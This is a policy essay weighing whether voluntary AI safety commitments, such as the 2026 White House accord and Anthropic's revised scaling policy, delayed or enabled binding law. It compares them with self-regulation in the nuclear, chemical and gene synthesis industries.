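Some of the companies were also asking for a law during this period. In June, Altman took a plan to Congress that included mandatory review of models. In September, he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI called for more government oversight, and Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Companies using voluntary rules to keep Congress away would be unlikely to ask for a law.

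Their requests were partly self-interested. Semafor reports that the industry wanted Congress to address the patchwork of state and local laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the main House proposal, a package that would for three years override state laws on how developers build models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). This legal pre-emption is different from displacement, but it could also leave people with less protection if the federal law were weaker than the state laws it replaced.

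### What the White House Accord leaves to the companies

The accord is one page long, and the Forum is not a party to it. Four Forum members signed it (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), as did Nvidia and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

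The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
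- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, much as four of them already do through the Forum. They added that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. This is evidence against the idea that the accord was meant to prevent legislation, although it doesn't commit them to supporting a particular bill.

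The table compares the accord with two bills before Congress in September 2026. The FRONTIER Act is the part of the House package that covers catastrophic risk.

| | White House Accord | Senator Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding | Binding |
| Who sets the standards | The companies | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Congress, with duties that depend on what a system can do |
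| Outside scrutiny | An auditor or evaluator that each company chooses | The board gets access to new models at least 45 days before release | Independent verification organisations |
| Safety incidents | Not among the four layers | Report within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger | Companies must report them |
| Position at the end of September | Signed | Blocked | Waiting for a committee hearing |

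On paper, both bills would be stronger than the accord, but they might have become weaker before passing. Warner's bill would leave the standards to a board that does not yet exist. He told the Senate that he had already pared the bill down as far as possible.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the accord, arguing that a voluntary agreement can adapt as the technology changes and that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the problems of government licensing. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. Cato concedes that the accord leaves open when and how the government may intervene.

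The enforcement argument would work for a precise promise, such as testing every model for biological uplift 30 days before release. A promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to enforce because almost any company could claim to have them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. One company could hire specialists for a three-month biological evaluation, another could hire a consultancy to check its paperwork, and both could say they had kept their promise.

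Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, criticises the accord for letting companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. He contrasts this with a 2023 episode in which H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to alert the president. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

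He proposes similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action:

| What would show that a barrier is weakening | What should be in place |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
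| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers |

This goes further than the Forum's consensus on thresholds, because the Forum's members never agreed on what a company should do once a model crossed a threshold. But "substantially" is no more precise than the companies' "significant". Panjabi's trigger in 2023 worked because epidemiologists know how to recognise sustained transmission. Biologists have no comparably settled way to recognise a substantial loss of barriers, and the one large laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

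Outside testing also depends on the companies' goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that testers' access varies between developers, that companies often decide what testers may examine, and that nothing requires a company to act on the findings. It recommends that the government require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys, and offer some protection from lawsuits to companies that submit their models and fix any problems found. SecureBio carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit from the rule, but it also knows from experience how much access companies give.

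In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat voluntary measures as one part of a much larger system. They warn that capabilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new actors through AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. They cover "critical gaps" in the handling of biological risks from general-purpose models, along with disease monitoring, tracing attacks to their source, and emergency response. Appendices cover legislative proposals, legal liability for the biological risks of AI models, and the Defense Production Act, the law that Biden used in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Much of this would require action by Congress or the president, so no agreement among AI companies could replace it.

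### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest example of a company changing its own rules unilaterally came in February 2026. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment, and no regulator had to approve the change. Anthropic issued three more versions by 26 May.

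Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. The first was a "zone of ambiguity", and its main example was biology. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

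The company's other reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company could provide alone. It cited a RAND report, which concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it reached that level of security might have had to pause indefinitely while its competitors continued.

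The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Critics could reply that if the company best known for its pledge could not keep it, other companies had less reason to make one.

Anthropic did keep the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had introduced in May 2025. It also promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and to let outside experts review them in certain circumstances. This gives the public more information than before, but a risk report cannot prevent the release of a dangerous model. The pledge to pause was valuable because it would have applied when stopping was expensive.

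The episode also complicates the displacement argument. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could add its own safeguards, present the evidence to officials and competitors, and persuade governments to act. Instead, unclear test results gave it a weak case, and federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. On this account, the lack of a law weakened the voluntary rule, whereas critics usually fear that voluntary rules delay laws. Anthropic had an interest in blaming the political climate for its retreat, but a company does face more pressure to abandon a costly promise when no law holds its rivals to the same standard.

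Governments can also abandon rules quickly, as when Trump revoked Biden's executive order in a day. An executive order is therefore not much more durable than a company's policy, although a president has to answer to voters for the change. A statute is harder to repeal because both houses of Congress would have to agree.

Companies sometimes hold back a model when no law requires it. The day before the accord, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that had failed its internal safety tests. The decision came after months of public incidents involving its AI agents, so it shows what a company will do under intense scrutiny. A less visible problem, such as a worrying result in an unpublished virology test, would put much less pressure on the company.

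### The argument that voluntary rules made law possible

Defenders of voluntary action can reply that officials knew too little to write good rules, that common practice among companies gave officials something to write into law, and that no binding rule was close to passing. If they are right, voluntary action did not delay binding rules and helped later laws pass sooner.

There is good evidence that parts of the US government were unprepared. SecureBio reports that when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. They raised their concerns through informal back channels, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. The company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose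 them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had given selected companies and agencies early access to its Mythos model so that they could repair their systems. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

However, a lack of expertise does not always justify waiting to regulate. The EU had independent experts draft its code of practice, and Britain was testing models for biological danger before the Forum's first brief. A government that is short of specialists can hire them. If it waits for companies to work out good practice, it will still depend on those companies later.

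The claim that companies gave legislators something to copy is stronger. In July 2023, seven companies, including all six of the Forum's present members, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced them together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the order three months later. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says that the order built on the commitments, which 15 companies had made by then. In this case the voluntary commitments did not delay a binding rule, though the promised legislation never followed.

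Anthropic claims a similar influence for its safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and governments then began to require them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But California's law requires developers to publish a framework and lets them decide most of their safeguards. Legislators adopted the part of voluntary practice that was easiest for companies to accept, so voluntary action may have weakened the law without preventing it.

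The weakest part of this argument is the claim that no binding rule was close. That is broadly true of Congress, but in California the stricter SB 1047 needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature when he vetoed it in 2024. The Forum had not yet published any of its biological briefs, so they could not have caused the veto. The companies' earlier safety frameworks may have made it easier for him by suggesting that developers were already managing the risk, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

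By September 2026, federal legislation was also a little closer. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. He called the process frustratingly slow. Eleven bills from his package had cleared a House committee that summer, but none had reached the floor.

### Three older industries

Other industries have tried to control dangerous technology through their own associations. Their records suggest which conditions self-regulation needs.

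American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the country belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their competitors have done, and the utilities' jointly owned insurer charges better-run plants less.

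INPO also worked alongside a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could fine an operator or close its plant. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of INPO, Rees (1994) treats that power as essential to the institute's success. His most telling case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO criticised for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then pressed the company's board for new leadership. The company's top executives left the following year.

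Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over INPO's first two decades, but nobody can separate its contribution from the regulator's. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, a problem that neither INPO nor the regulator had caught.

The chemical industry created Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and required its members to follow codes covering areas such as pollution and plant safety. For years the programme had no independent inspections and no penalties for members who fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used companies' reports of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical makers, and found that members improved no faster.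 Without penalties, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while changing very little. The association later made outside certification a condition of membership.

DNA manufacturers are the closest comparison to the Forum, because they also try to keep their products from being used to make biological weapons. Since 2009, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have voluntarily screened their customers and the sequences they order. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Their work showed that screening was practical, which made a law easier to design, but by 2026 there was still no US federal law covering all suppliers.

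This long wait is consistent with the argument that voluntary action displaced binding rules, but it could also have other causes. Some of the largest manufacturers have asked for a law, and in June 2026 so did executives from five of the Forum's members. Panjabi notes that the Senate's screening bill has nonetheless not moved since January. The industry was not blocking a law, so its voluntary rules explain at most a small part of the delay.

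The table compares the three associations with the Forum.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Gene synthesis consortium | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can step in | Yes | For pollution law, but not for the programme's codes | Not for most American suppliers | In the EU and some US states |
| Inspection by people outside the company | Yes | No | Members screen their own orders | No |
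| A cost for falling short | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible closure by the regulator | Little or none | None in law | No stated penalty |
| Coverage | Every American operator | Members of the main trade association | About 80% of capacity | Six companies |
| Results that outsiders can measure | Unplanned shutdowns, accidents | Toxic emissions | Very little | Very little |

The Forum's members, like INPO's, have reason to worry about each other's mistakes. Rees's title refers to this fear among nuclear operators. The fear gives companies a motive to help a careless member improve, but Peach Bottom's managers did not change until the regulator acted.

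In most other respects the Forum resembles Responsible Care in its early years. The Forum also leaves out developers whose models an attacker could use instead of a member's. INPO did not have this problem, because nobody could run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence.

The Forum could adopt some of INPO's features without waiting for Congress. Its members could inspect one another's biological tests, as nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and make admission depend on the results. The outside auditors in the White House Accord could do some of this for the four members that signed, if they used common methods. The companies would resist showing their models to competitors, but utilities accepted similar scrutiny once they believed that another accident could close the whole industry.

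Measuring results would be harder in AI. Utilities could count unplanned shutdowns, and King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because a 1986 law required companies to report their toxic emissions. There is no similar public count of attempts to misuse AI in biology. In 2026 Anthropic chose to disclose five cases of biological misuse, including one involving a researcher who was studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Outsiders can't tell whether other companies found fewer cases, looked less carefully or decided not to report them.
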